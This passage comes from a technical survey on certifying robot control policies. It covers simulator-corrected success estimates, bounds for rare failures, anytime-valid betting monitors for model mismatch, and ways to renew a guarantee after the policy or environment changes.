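In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) turned this estimator into SureSim, a method whose confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials. They tested it on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The paired simulations used 3D models that software generated from a single photograph of each object, and the simulation-only runs used more than 2,100 additional objects from a public repository.

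They evaluated two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects too. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Runs earned partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, so the results are average scores, not satisfaction probabilities. To make the simulated scores more predictive, they averaged each one over 20 starting positions close to the real one.

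For each policy they repeatedly drew 60 paired trials from their data and computed 90% confidence intervals.

| | Diffusion policy | π₀, four starting positions | π₀, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and simulated scores | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
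| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the policy's 60 real "trials" was an average over five starting positions, so they took 300 runs of the arm. The variances suggest that unlimited simulation could have saved almost half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, partly because the interval is valid at every sample size. Such an interval has to allow for differences between real and simulated scores anywhere from −1 to 1, whereas a score itself lies between 0 and 1.

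The last column excludes the hardest starting position. Without it, the policy scored close to the maximum almost every time, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. Certification is likely to face the same problem, since a policy worth certifying also succeeds almost every time. If a policy succeeds in 99% of real runs and the simulator gets the outcome wrong in 3% of settings, the differences between real and simulated outcomes have about three times the variance of the real outcomes, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the real runs alone.

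Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that both groups of objects come from the same distribution is also weak here. With four starting positions, π₀'s simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the repository's. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real scores averaged 0.83. The gap could be due to chance, or the repository's objects could be harder to handle.

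The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, and that pairing them with simulation saves up to a quarter of those runs if simulated and real results are highly correlated, but none if the correlation is near zero.

### Giving the simulator less weight

The estimator can be improved by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a weight β. A weight of 1 gives the estimator above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. This is the classical method of control variates, which reduces the noise in one quantity by using a correlated quantity whose average is easier to determine. With the best weight and k simulation-only runs, the variance is

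(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(real outcome),

where ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. At the best weight, even a poor simulator cannot increase the variance. For pass-or-fail outcomes and unlimited simulation, the best weight is the difference in real success rates that had to exceed 50 points above. In the example it is 0.67, which reduces the variance by 25% instead of the 19% from plain subtraction.

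Paired pass-or-fail results for real robots are rare, but *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports enough to calculate the effect. Five policies for a low-cost arm each attempted 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on a real table. One was an agent that planned with the language model GPT-6.1 Sol and grasped with the policy Galaxea 0.5. The last two columns follow from Hickok's counts, assuming unlimited further simulation.

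| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Change in variance, plain subtraction | Change in variance, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | −11% | −20% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | +36% | −8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | +88% | −4% |
| π₀.₅ | 49% | 18% | +77% | −13% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | −38% | −57% |

Plain subtraction would have made the estimate worse for three of the five policies, even though the simulator ranked all five correctly. The correction depends on predicting which individual runs succeed, and a simulator can rank policies correctly by average success rate without doing that. All these percentages are rough because each policy had only 45 trials.

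Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, obtained much larger gains from control variates in driving. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives in detail, and its results correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, reaching 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. Using 138 paired episodes and 781 simulated ones, they cut the variance of the average by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have taken 807 real episodes. Across two measures and two types of road, the reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

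These measures were distances, which a faithful reconstruction can reproduce closely. The correlation is often lower for pass-or-fail results, because a tiny difference can change the result. Another of their experiments used a simulation with non-reactive traffic in place of one with reactive traffic, which takes more computation. The correlation was about 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision at an intersection. With their 565 paired and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a reduction of only 13%.

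For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and control variates reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 paired trials to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They state that achieving the same precision would otherwise have required 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 trials used for training. The variances they report correspond to about 6% more tests.

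### Intervals that are too narrow

The best weight is unknown, and estimating it from a few paired trials can invalidate the confidence level. The usual procedure picks the weight that minimizes the estimated variance in those trials, then uses that minimum to calculate the interval. Mani and colleagues prove that this estimated variance is always lower than the estimate from real trials alone, unless the measured correlation is exactly zero. It is lower even if the simulator's output is pure noise and the true variance has risen. In one of their tests, which used predicted protein structures with a correlation of 0.81, the intervals from 20 labelled examples contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals calculated without the predictions.

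The engineer can avoid this by splitting the paired trials in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. The simulator then has to be informative enough to offset errors in the weight. For normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, Mani and colleagues show that the correlation between simulated and real results must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 paired trials and 0.19 for 60. Without splitting, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2). They suggest the threshold with splitting as a rule of thumb for other data. With 45 trials, it is 0.22, and the correlation for GR00T N1.7 in Hickok's results is only 0.20.

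Badithela and colleagues found the same problem with Sim2Val's control-variate intervals. They generated artificial data with a known average, using 100 paired values and up to 10,000 simulated ones. As they added simulated values, the intervals missed the true average more often than their confidence level allowed. In most cases, the intervals became unreliable just when they became narrower than SureSim's, which kept their stated confidence throughout. At 99% confidence, the Sim2Val intervals were both narrower and reliable, but a tester with real data cannot check which case applies.

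One way to construct a valid interval is to calculate separate intervals for the simulated average and the average difference, then add them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses this method to test fine manipulation and assigns about nine-tenths of the permitted error rate to the difference. SureSim's main version calculates a single interval from all the data and needs far fewer simulations to reach its narrowest width.

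None of these intervals remains valid if a tester keeps adding real trials until the result looks good. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) addresses this by combining simulators with anytime-valid intervals, and illustrates the method with synthetic examples.

### Correcting without pairs

Pairing requires the engineer to recreate each real setting in the simulator. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a learned prediction of the real result. In their experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. They first trained a small neural network on 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy to predict success from an image of the starting position, then refined it on real runs of the policy under test.

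The estimate is the average prediction over 200 photographs of real starting positions, plus the average error of the predictions in 100 real runs. The real runs were divided into groups so that the network never predicted a run it had trained on. The simulated runs affect only the quality of the predictions, so they cannot bias the estimate. The variance was consistently lower than with the 100 real runs alone. In a driving experiment that used results from five earlier versions of a policy, the variance fell by 38.4%, although a detailed simulation stood in for real driving. The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which can be poor if failures are rare.

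### Rare failures

Suppose an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 0.1% of real runs, and neither the simulated nor the real runs contain a failure. The policy may never fail, or it may fail in slightly more than 0.1% of real runs for a reason the simulator leaves out, such as a worn cable. The simulated runs are the same in both cases, so only real trials can distinguish them. A method that is valid for every simulator therefore needs as many failure-free real trials as the binomial bound requires without a simulator, which is 2,995 here.

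| Failure probability to certify | Real trials needed if none fails | Testing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 104 days |

The 20 to 25% saving in real trials in SureSim's experiments doesn't carry over when no real trial fails, because the real outcomes then have no variation to predict from simulation results. An engineer can reduce the number of real trials needed by assuming something about the simulator, such as that every real failure would also occur in simulation, but the certificate then depends on that assumption.

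Measuring a small failure probability takes even more trials than bounding it. Estimating a failure probability of 0.1% with a standard error of one-tenth of that value requires about 100,000 real trials. A simulator whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones would reduce this to about 19,000. Halving the failure probability roughly doubles both numbers.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes another use of simulators, identifying difficult settings so that engineers can run more of the real trials there. This method, called importance sampling, reweights each result to account for the uneven sampling. It can save many trials if real failures occur where the simulator predicts them. If they occur elsewhere, engineers will sample those settings less often than without this method and may miss the failures.

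### The settings behind the correction

The correction estimates the average error over the sampled settings, which can hide large differences between them. For GR00T N1.7, Hickok's simulator overstated the success rate by 31 percentage points across all tasks. When the task was to put a single object in a bin, the policy succeeded in all nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones, partly because the real bin was lighter and moved more easily. When the task was to move an object in a given direction, it succeeded four times in simulation and four times in real trials. An operator who used the arm only for the bin task and subtracted 31 points from the simulated rate would expect 69% success, but the observed rate was 33%.

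The error also changes with the policy. Galaxea 0.5's success rate was 13 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality. Subtracting 13 points from GR00T N1.7's simulated success rate would give an estimate of 42%, but its real success rate was 24%. The engineer therefore needs new paired trials for each policy.

In X4Val's driving experiments, Luo and colleagues estimated a policy's average prediction error on German roads. They trained the predictor on American results but computed the final estimate from German scenes alone. The estimate therefore applies only to conditions like those in the German sample, however varied the American data were. In the Sim2Val paper, Luo and colleagues warn that developers often collect test data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations. The corrected average then describes those situations rather than ordinary use, unless the engineer knows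 how much each kind was oversampled and reweights the results.

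## Detecting in operation that the model no longer holds

Paired trials measure the simulator's error under the conditions of the trials. Those conditions can change once the machine is in use, so the engineer also needs a check that runs during operation.

One option is to count failures. Suppose a certificate puts the failure probability at 0.3% or less, but the true value has risen to 2%. Even if the test is tuned to that exact value, it takes about 142 runs to notice with a 5% limit on false alarms, and about three of those runs fail. A monitor can instead test the certificate's premise that each next state follows a distribution the model allows. Every step then supplies evidence, and an alarm can come before any run has failed. (The conformal monitors described earlier do a different job, which is to predict whether the current run will meet its specification.)

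### Betting against the model

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, design such monitors for interval models, including those learned from data. As in Kueffner and colleagues' confidence sequences, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1, but here the bets are against a whole set of distributions instead of one candidate probability. A bet assigns a payoff to each possible next state, and it is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. When the next state x occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the payoff e(x). After t steps, the wealth is therefore

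W_t = e₁(x₁) · e₂(x₂) · … · e_t(x_t).

The bettor may use everything observed so far to choose the next bet. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For a = 5%, the threshold is 20. The monitor raises an alarm immediately if a state occurs that the model rules out.

As long as the model holds, this wealth is a test supermartingale, a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and never has an expected next value above its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a, as it was for the confidence sequences. To see why when a = 0.05, suppose the bettor stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. The expected wealth at any step is still at most 1. If more than 5% of runs had reached 20 by then, those runs alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected wealth,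 which is impossible. This holds at every step, so the 5% limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

Kurečka and colleagues' example is a robot on a line of cells. In the model, each attempt to move one cell left or right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the robot slips one cell the other way. A wind that the model omits raises the actual success probability of a rightward move to 0.95. For each rightward move, the bettor chooses a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. Under the model, the expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair.

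| Rightward move | Result | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | success | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | success | 1.1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | slip | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | success | 1.1 | 0.59 |

A slip wipes out the gains from almost ten successful moves, but the wind makes slips rare. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.0447

per move. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, the wealth reaches 20 after about 3.00 / 0.0447, or 67, rightward moves.

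More aggressive bets can do worse. Payoffs of 1/0.85 for success and 0 for a slip are also fair, and their expected payoff in the wind is higher, but the first slip permanently reduces the wealth to zero. This bettor raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a probability of 38%.

The bettor's wealth grows fastest when each bet pays the ratio of the outcome's true probability to its probability under the closest distribution the model allows, with closeness measured by KL divergence. Here the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, and the alarm comes after about 59 moves. In practice, the bettor must estimate the true distribution. If the model allows the estimated distribution, every payoff is 1 and the bettor risks nothing.

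Kurečka and colleagues prove that for interval models, and for some more general ones, every monitor with a valid false-alarm limit has a corresponding betting monitor that raises its alarm no later. An engineer can therefore consider only betting monitors without delaying the alarm, and the remaining problem is how to learn good bets.

### Learning which bets to place

**Testing each transition** means estimating the next-state probabilities separately for every state. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) tests a single known transition matrix this way. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a set of matrices. Its test finds the matrix in that set closest to the observed frequencies and raises an alarm when the remaining discrepancy exceeds a threshold.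 The test assumes that the system keeps returning to every state, which excludes a drone that stays crashed.

Sethi and colleagues prove that their detection time is the best possible as the false-alarm probability approaches zero. A probability of 5% is far from that limit. With 13 states, each visited 100 times, their threshold is about 507 on the logarithmic scale. The 5% false-alarm probability accounts for only 3 of this, and the rest allows for error in the estimated probabilities.

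**Pooling a score over all states** takes much less learning. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the model's predictions against what happened, for example with the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. It then gives an anytime-valid interval for the average expected score so far. Kurečka and colleagues turn the scores into bets.

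Pooling can hide an error completely. Suppose the model predicts success with probability 0.75, the middle of the allowed range. The Brier score is then 0.125 for a success and 1.125 for a slip, which averages 0.375 if the prediction is correct. With the wind, the average is 0.175 for rightward moves and 0.575 for leftward ones, because a leftward move now succeeds only 55% of the time. If the robot tries each direction equally often, the overall average is 0.375, as predicted. But the robot moves right 70% of the time, while the interval model allows at most 60%.

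**A mixture of linear monitors**, designed by Kurečka and colleagues, lets the engineer choose which features of a transition the bets depend on, such as the predicted probability or the position of the next cell. A short list of parameters, shared by all states, determines how strongly each feature affects the bets. The right parameters are unknown, so the monitor divides its initial wealth equally among 300 randomly drawn sets of them and raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. One good set can trigger the alarm alone by multiplying its share by 6,000. Compared with betting everything on that set from the start, dividing the wealth lowers its logarithm by at most ln 300, or about 5.7, which takes about 128 moves to make up at the growth rate in the example.

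The table shows average detection times for a line of 13 cells and a robot that tries to move left 90% of the time. Detection takes longer than in the first example because leftward moves reveal the wind less clearly.

| Monitor | Steps with the best fixed parameters | Steps when it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal monitor that knows the wind | 130 | |
| Separate test of each transition | | 2,100 |
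| Pooled Brier score | 650 | 1,200 |
| Linear mixture using position | 175 | 350 |

The transition-wise monitor has to learn the effect of the wind separately in each cell, whereas the linear mixture learns it once for all cells because the engineer chose features that can describe a steady push in one direction.

### Results on 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues compared the monitors on 925 cases in 23 environments. Eighteen of the environments were standard Markov chains with altered transition probabilities in the model, and five were grids or lines with an unmodelled wind. Each case had 300 simulated trajectories of 10,000 steps, and the false-alarm limit was 5%. In the 148 cases where the model allowed the true system, no monitor's false-alarm rate exceeded that limit.

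The detection results cover only the 210,221 trajectories in which an ideal monitor that knew the truth raised an alarm. The linear mixture missed 5.0% of these, the pooled score 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. These figures are somewhat flattering because they exclude the mismatched trajectories that even the ideal monitor missed. The other 777 cases had a real mismatch and supplied 233,100 trajectories, and the ideal monitor raised no alarm in about 10% of them.

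In the windy environments, a linear mixture that used position detected almost twice as many trajectories as one that used only the predicted probabilities. The mixture with position also detected 3.0 times as many as the pooled score and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor, while Sethi and colleagues' original test detected none. But position is an ideal feature for detecting a steady wind, and an engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong may choose features that don't reveal the problem.

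### Testing a proof of safety directly

Some certificates rest on a proof instead of test runs. A barrier certificate, for example, is a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 outside the safe region and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the function's value at the start. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) let the bettor wager that this function will rise. The bettor's wealth grows if the function rises too often or too far. The monitor doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, and it ignores model errors that leave the proof's condition intact.

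### Changes that begin late

A bettor can lose a lot of wealth before anything goes wrong. Suppose the windy-line robot first makes 1,000 rightward moves in calm air and succeeds 75% of the time. With payoffs of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a failure, the logarithm of the wealth falls to about −158. After the wind starts, the alarm takes about 3,600 moves to go off, compared with 67 without the calm period.

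To remedy this, Giacobbe and colleagues hold back part of the initial wealth and use it to start new bets at intervals. In their example schedule, the bet that starts after ten intervals receives 0.5% of the original wealth. If an interval is 100 moves, this bet starts when the wind does and raises the alarm after about 185 moves. The false-alarm limit still holds because the new bets use only existing wealth.

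Giving recent observations more weight also helps the monitor detect violations sooner. In one of Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, a violation began partway through the run. The median detection delay was 3,204 observations when the monitor weighted all past observations equally, and 575 when it favored recent ones using a well-chosen time scale. Using a mixture of five time scales gave a delay of 668, with no need to choose the right scale in advance.

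Cao and colleagues instead reset the wealth at the start of every run. The false-alarm limit then applies to each run separately, so with a 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent flights can be as high as 99.4%. To keep that chance within 5%, the engineer can give each flight a limit of 0.05%. This raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and increases detection time in the windy-line example from 67 moves to 170.

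### What the absence of an alarm shows

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed ones. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm limit. Even a working monitor can miss a real error, as the fixed bets of 1.1 and 0.4 show.

| True success probability of a rightward move | Chance that the fixed bets ever raise an alarm | Moves needed with the best possible bets |
|---|---|---|
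| 0.85 (allowed by the model) | 3% | |
| 0.86 | 6% | 7,500 |
| 0.90 | 67% | 275 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 59 |

At 0.90 the model is wrong, but the fixed bets lose wealth on average, and a third of runs never raise an alarm. At 0.86, a run is almost as likely to raise no alarm as when the model is right. The last column shows that detecting a small error takes a long time even with the best bets.

Giacobbe and colleagues found the same with a controller whose commands had become 5% too weak. This violated the certificate's condition at every step, but their three monitors raised alarms in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the commands were 20% too weak, all three raised an alarm in every run.

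Silence can count as evidence against an error that is large and persistent enough. Giacobbe and colleagues normalise each bet's outcome to a score that averages zero or less if the condition holds. If the average score instead stays at or above ε, and no score exceeds 1, a bettor who always stakes the fraction ε/2 raises an alarm with probability at least 95% within

(8/ε²) × ln(1/(0.05 × 0.05))

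steps, where one 0.05 is the false-alarm limit and the other the permitted chance of a miss. For ε = 0.1 that is about 4,800 steps, and for ε = 0.01 about 480,000. If no alarm has come by then, an error of that size has probably not been present throughout. Smaller or intermittent errors remain possible.

The monitor also checks the model only in the states the machine visits. If a drone has spent a month in open air, the absence of alarms is no evidence that the model is accurate about air currents near a wall. Henzinger and colleagues therefore claim to measure a model's alignment only "thus far".

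Kurečka and colleagues' monitor does not test some of the certificate's premises. It places no restriction on the starting state or on how the machine chooses its actions. If someone installs a new policy, or always starts the drone in a bad position, the transition probabilities can still match the model. The monitor then raises no alarm, even though the certificate no longer applies.

### Harm without an alarm, and alarms without harm

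With the bets of 1.1 and 0.4, accumulating enough evidence for an alarm takes at least 32 rightward moves, even if every move succeeds. But a robot that starts in the middle of a 13-cell line can reach either end in six moves.

Cao and colleagues measured this problem with a robot arm. The arm attempted three tasks under six kinds of fault, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, in 180 runs. It left its permitted workspace in 83 runs when nothing stopped it, and in 19 when it stopped at the alarm. In some of those 19 runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. To raise alarms sooner, the monitor used a lower threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

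An alarm is evidence of a mismatch, which may be harmless or even helpful. If the windy-line robot's task is to reach the right-hand end, the wind makes success more likely. The alarm after 67 moves then correctly signals a mismatch, but the certified lower bound on the satisfaction probability still holds.

Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which the real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One connects two states within a group of safe states and is harmless. The other leads out of that group and reduces the probability of staying safe forever from 0.9 to 0. A betting monitor would raise the same alarm the first time either occurred. Their weighted monitor counts departures from the safe group 20 times as heavily as other transitions, but the engineer has to identify the important transitions in advance.

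Monitors that test a proof of safety can also raise alarms even when the system stays safe. Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated a system's barrier certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million simulated runs, but the system never left its safe region. The alarms stopped after they retrained the barrier function for the disturbed system.

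## Renewing a guarantee after the policy or the environment changes

An engineer sometimes learns of a change without an alarm, as when someone reports a water spill on the warehouse floor or the developer installs a new version of the policy. The old certificate does not cover the new situation, but it may still imply a weaker guarantee, and calculating that guarantee can take much less work than certifying the policy from scratch.

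### A change in one part of the state space

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) starts from a certificate based on a proof instead of test runs. The certificate is a function C that gives every state a non-negative value, much like the barrier certificates that a monitor can test. C is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. At every other state outside the target, C either falls on average by some fixed amount per step or is at least 1/(1 − ρ). By Ville's inequality, the probability that C ever rises from 1 to v is at most 1/v, so a run becomes unsafe with probability at most 1 − ρ. The other runs reach the target because C cannot fall forever.

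Now suppose the dynamics change in a known region, in an unknown way. From any state outside the region, C still falls on average, because that condition concerns only the next step. If m is the lowest value of C inside the region, a run therefore enters it with probability at most 1/m. Counting every entry as a failure gives

new threshold = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

If m is below 1, none of the guarantee carries over. Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same function cannot support a higher threshold without more information about the change, since the region might trap the robot forever.

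In one example, a robot moves through nine rooms, and a certificate guarantees that it gets from room 4 to room 5 with probability at least 0.88. Water then spills in room 2. The lowest value of C there is about 3.3, so the threshold drops to 0.70, even though the robot may almost never enter room 2 on this task. The threshold drops because C was lower in room 2 than it could have been, and the original proof did not require a higher value.

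A longer journey, from room 0 to room 8, uses a separate policy for each leg, and its threshold is the product of the legs' thresholds. The original route, which passes through room 2, loses its guarantee completely. Once every leg's threshold has been recalculated, a shortest-path program finds another route without any retraining. Its threshold is 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34.

Lutz and colleagues tested single legs on 63 tasks, pairing each of nine legs with each of seven possible changed rooms. Recertifying from scratch took 919 seconds on average and gave an average threshold of 0.51. Starting from the old certificate was about ten times faster, and VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster. Both gave higher thresholds on average than recertifying from scratch, and starting from the old certificate gave the highest. For two of the nine legs, C was high in every room except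 the first and last. On those two legs, VeRecycle's thresholds averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 when starting from the old certificate and 0.53 from scratch.

The results for the whole journey show the same weakness when the changed room is next to the target, where the certificates were loose:

| Method | Changed room next to the target | Other changed rooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
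| Recertification from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Recertification from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

All three methods assumed the worst about the changed room. An engineer who measured the new dynamics might find that the water hardly matters.

The method also requires the engineer to know where the change is. A worn drive belt affects every state, including the starting states, where C is at most 1, so no useful threshold remains.

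The same idea works for a certificate based on counting if the engineer kept the trajectories. Suppose none of 1,000 test runs failed, but 12 of them passed through the room that is now wet. The change has no effect on a run until it enters that room, so counting the 12 as failures gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1.9% on the new failure probability, regardless of how the water affects runs that enter the room.

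### A limit on how much the policy changes

When the policy changes, testing the new one in a simulator usually takes little time or compute. A bound that needs no new runs is more useful on a physical machine, where the engineer wants to know the risk before the new policy takes control.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive one from the largest ratio between the new and old action probabilities. Suppose that in every state, the new policy is at most α times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. If the environment and the starting states stay the same, the only factors in a trajectory's probability that change are the policy's, one per step, so no trajectory of T steps becomes more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the trajectories that violate the specification gives

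new violation probability ≤ α^T × old violation probability.

The table starts from an old violation probability of at most 0.9%, the value in their experiment.

| Largest ratio α | 21 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.92% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 2.4% | no guarantee |
| 1.05 | 2.5% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1.12 | 9.7% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1.25 | 98% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

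To keep the bound below twice its old value over the drone's ten-second flight of 500 steps, the new policy can't raise any action's probability by more than 0.14% (relative). The policy must also be random, because if a deterministic policy changes its action in even one state, the ratio of the new action's probability to its old one is infinite.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues reduced the control frequency tenfold and limited episodes to 21 steps to keep the bound useful. To get the robot to the goal sooner, they took a faster policy and replaced its action distribution at each step with the closest one within the ratio limit. With α = 1.12, the guaranteed upper bound on the violation probability rose from 0.9% to about 10%, while the average time to the goal fell by only 2%, from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

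The actual risk rose far less. For α between 1 and 1.25, upper bounds from 1,000 test episodes stayed at about 2.5%. For a policy trained under the ratio limit, the bound was still 2.5% at α = 100, and episodes were 14% shorter than at the start. The proof must hold even for a policy that puts all its extra probability on the actions that lead to violations, which Cloete and colleagues' policy did not do.

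The theorem also covers changes in the environment and the starting states, with a separate ratio for each. If a change makes a previously impossible transition possible, that transition has no finite ratio, and the KL divergence has the same problem.

### Adjusting the threshold after every run

Both methods deal with one known change. If the environment keeps changing in unknown ways, an engineer can instead correct a conformal threshold after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a single adjustable number. Let δ be the permitted rate of misses, where a miss is a score above the threshold. For flight t, the method sets the threshold using a working rate δ_t, then updates it:

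δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With δ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and so tends to raise the threshold. Each success raises the rate by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel one miss.

If the working rate falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no miss can occur, so the rate can never drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Since the rate is just its starting value plus the sum of all the updates, the number of misses cannot drift far from its target either. After T flights, the observed miss rate differs from δ by at most

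(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the values above and δ₁ = 10%, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 flights and 1.8 after 10,000. The result needs no assumption about the data, so it would hold even if an opponent chose every flight.

However, the guarantee does not apply to any particular flight. A useless method could meet the target exactly by setting an infinite threshold for nine flights and an impossibly low one for the tenth. With adaptive conformal inference starting from a working rate of 10%, a sudden storm could cause 23 misses in a row before the threshold became infinite and the monitor could no longer predict success for any flight. A step size of 0.05 would limit the series to three misses, but the threshold would then swing widely even in steady weather. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the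 usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% coverage target. For four of them, coverage with a fixed working rate strayed far from the target over two-year periods. For Fannie Mae, it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage with their adaptive method stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The method needs feedback after every prediction, such as the true volatility that a trader learns the next day, so a drone operator would have to measure the robustness of every flight.

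### Updates that change their own calibration data

Adaptive conformal inference treats the data as given, but when an engineer uses the threshold to design the policy, the threshold affects the data through the policy. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, June 2026), the threshold is a safety margin r that allows for errors in a model of the dynamics. The margin determines the controller, which determines the states the machine visits. Those states determine the model's error and therefore the margin.

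In their example, this loop makes a safe system unsafe. A vehicle on a line must keep its position x at 0 or above. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1. The model predicts that a command u produces velocity u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always commands −0.3, which drives the vehicle away from the boundary, so no run fails. Over two seconds, the model's velocity error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

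The engineer therefore builds a controller with a margin of 1.34. To keep that margin, the controller must command at least 1.34 − 0.5x, a strong push in the direction that is safe in the model. This drives the real vehicle across the boundary in every run. The model's error now exceeds 1.34 in every run, because the commands are larger than any in the calibration data.

Their remedy is to limit how much the error can grow when the policy changes. Let q be the threshold measured under the current policy. If changing the margin from r_old to r_new can raise the error by at most κ|r_new − r_old|, then the new margin is large enough if

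r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

The method appeared earlier in Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, where the margin allows for errors in predicting how others will move. In one of its simulations, a drone flies among five others, starting with a margin of 8 metres and with κ = 0.6. Data from the first policy give q = 1.31 metres. Adopting that margin at once would ignore how the other drones might react when this one flies closer. The smallest margin that satisfies the inequality is

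(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres.

The margin is the measured 1.31 metres plus an allowance of 2.51 metres for the reaction. The engineer then collects data under the new policy and repeats the calculation. After five updates, the margin was about 1 metre.

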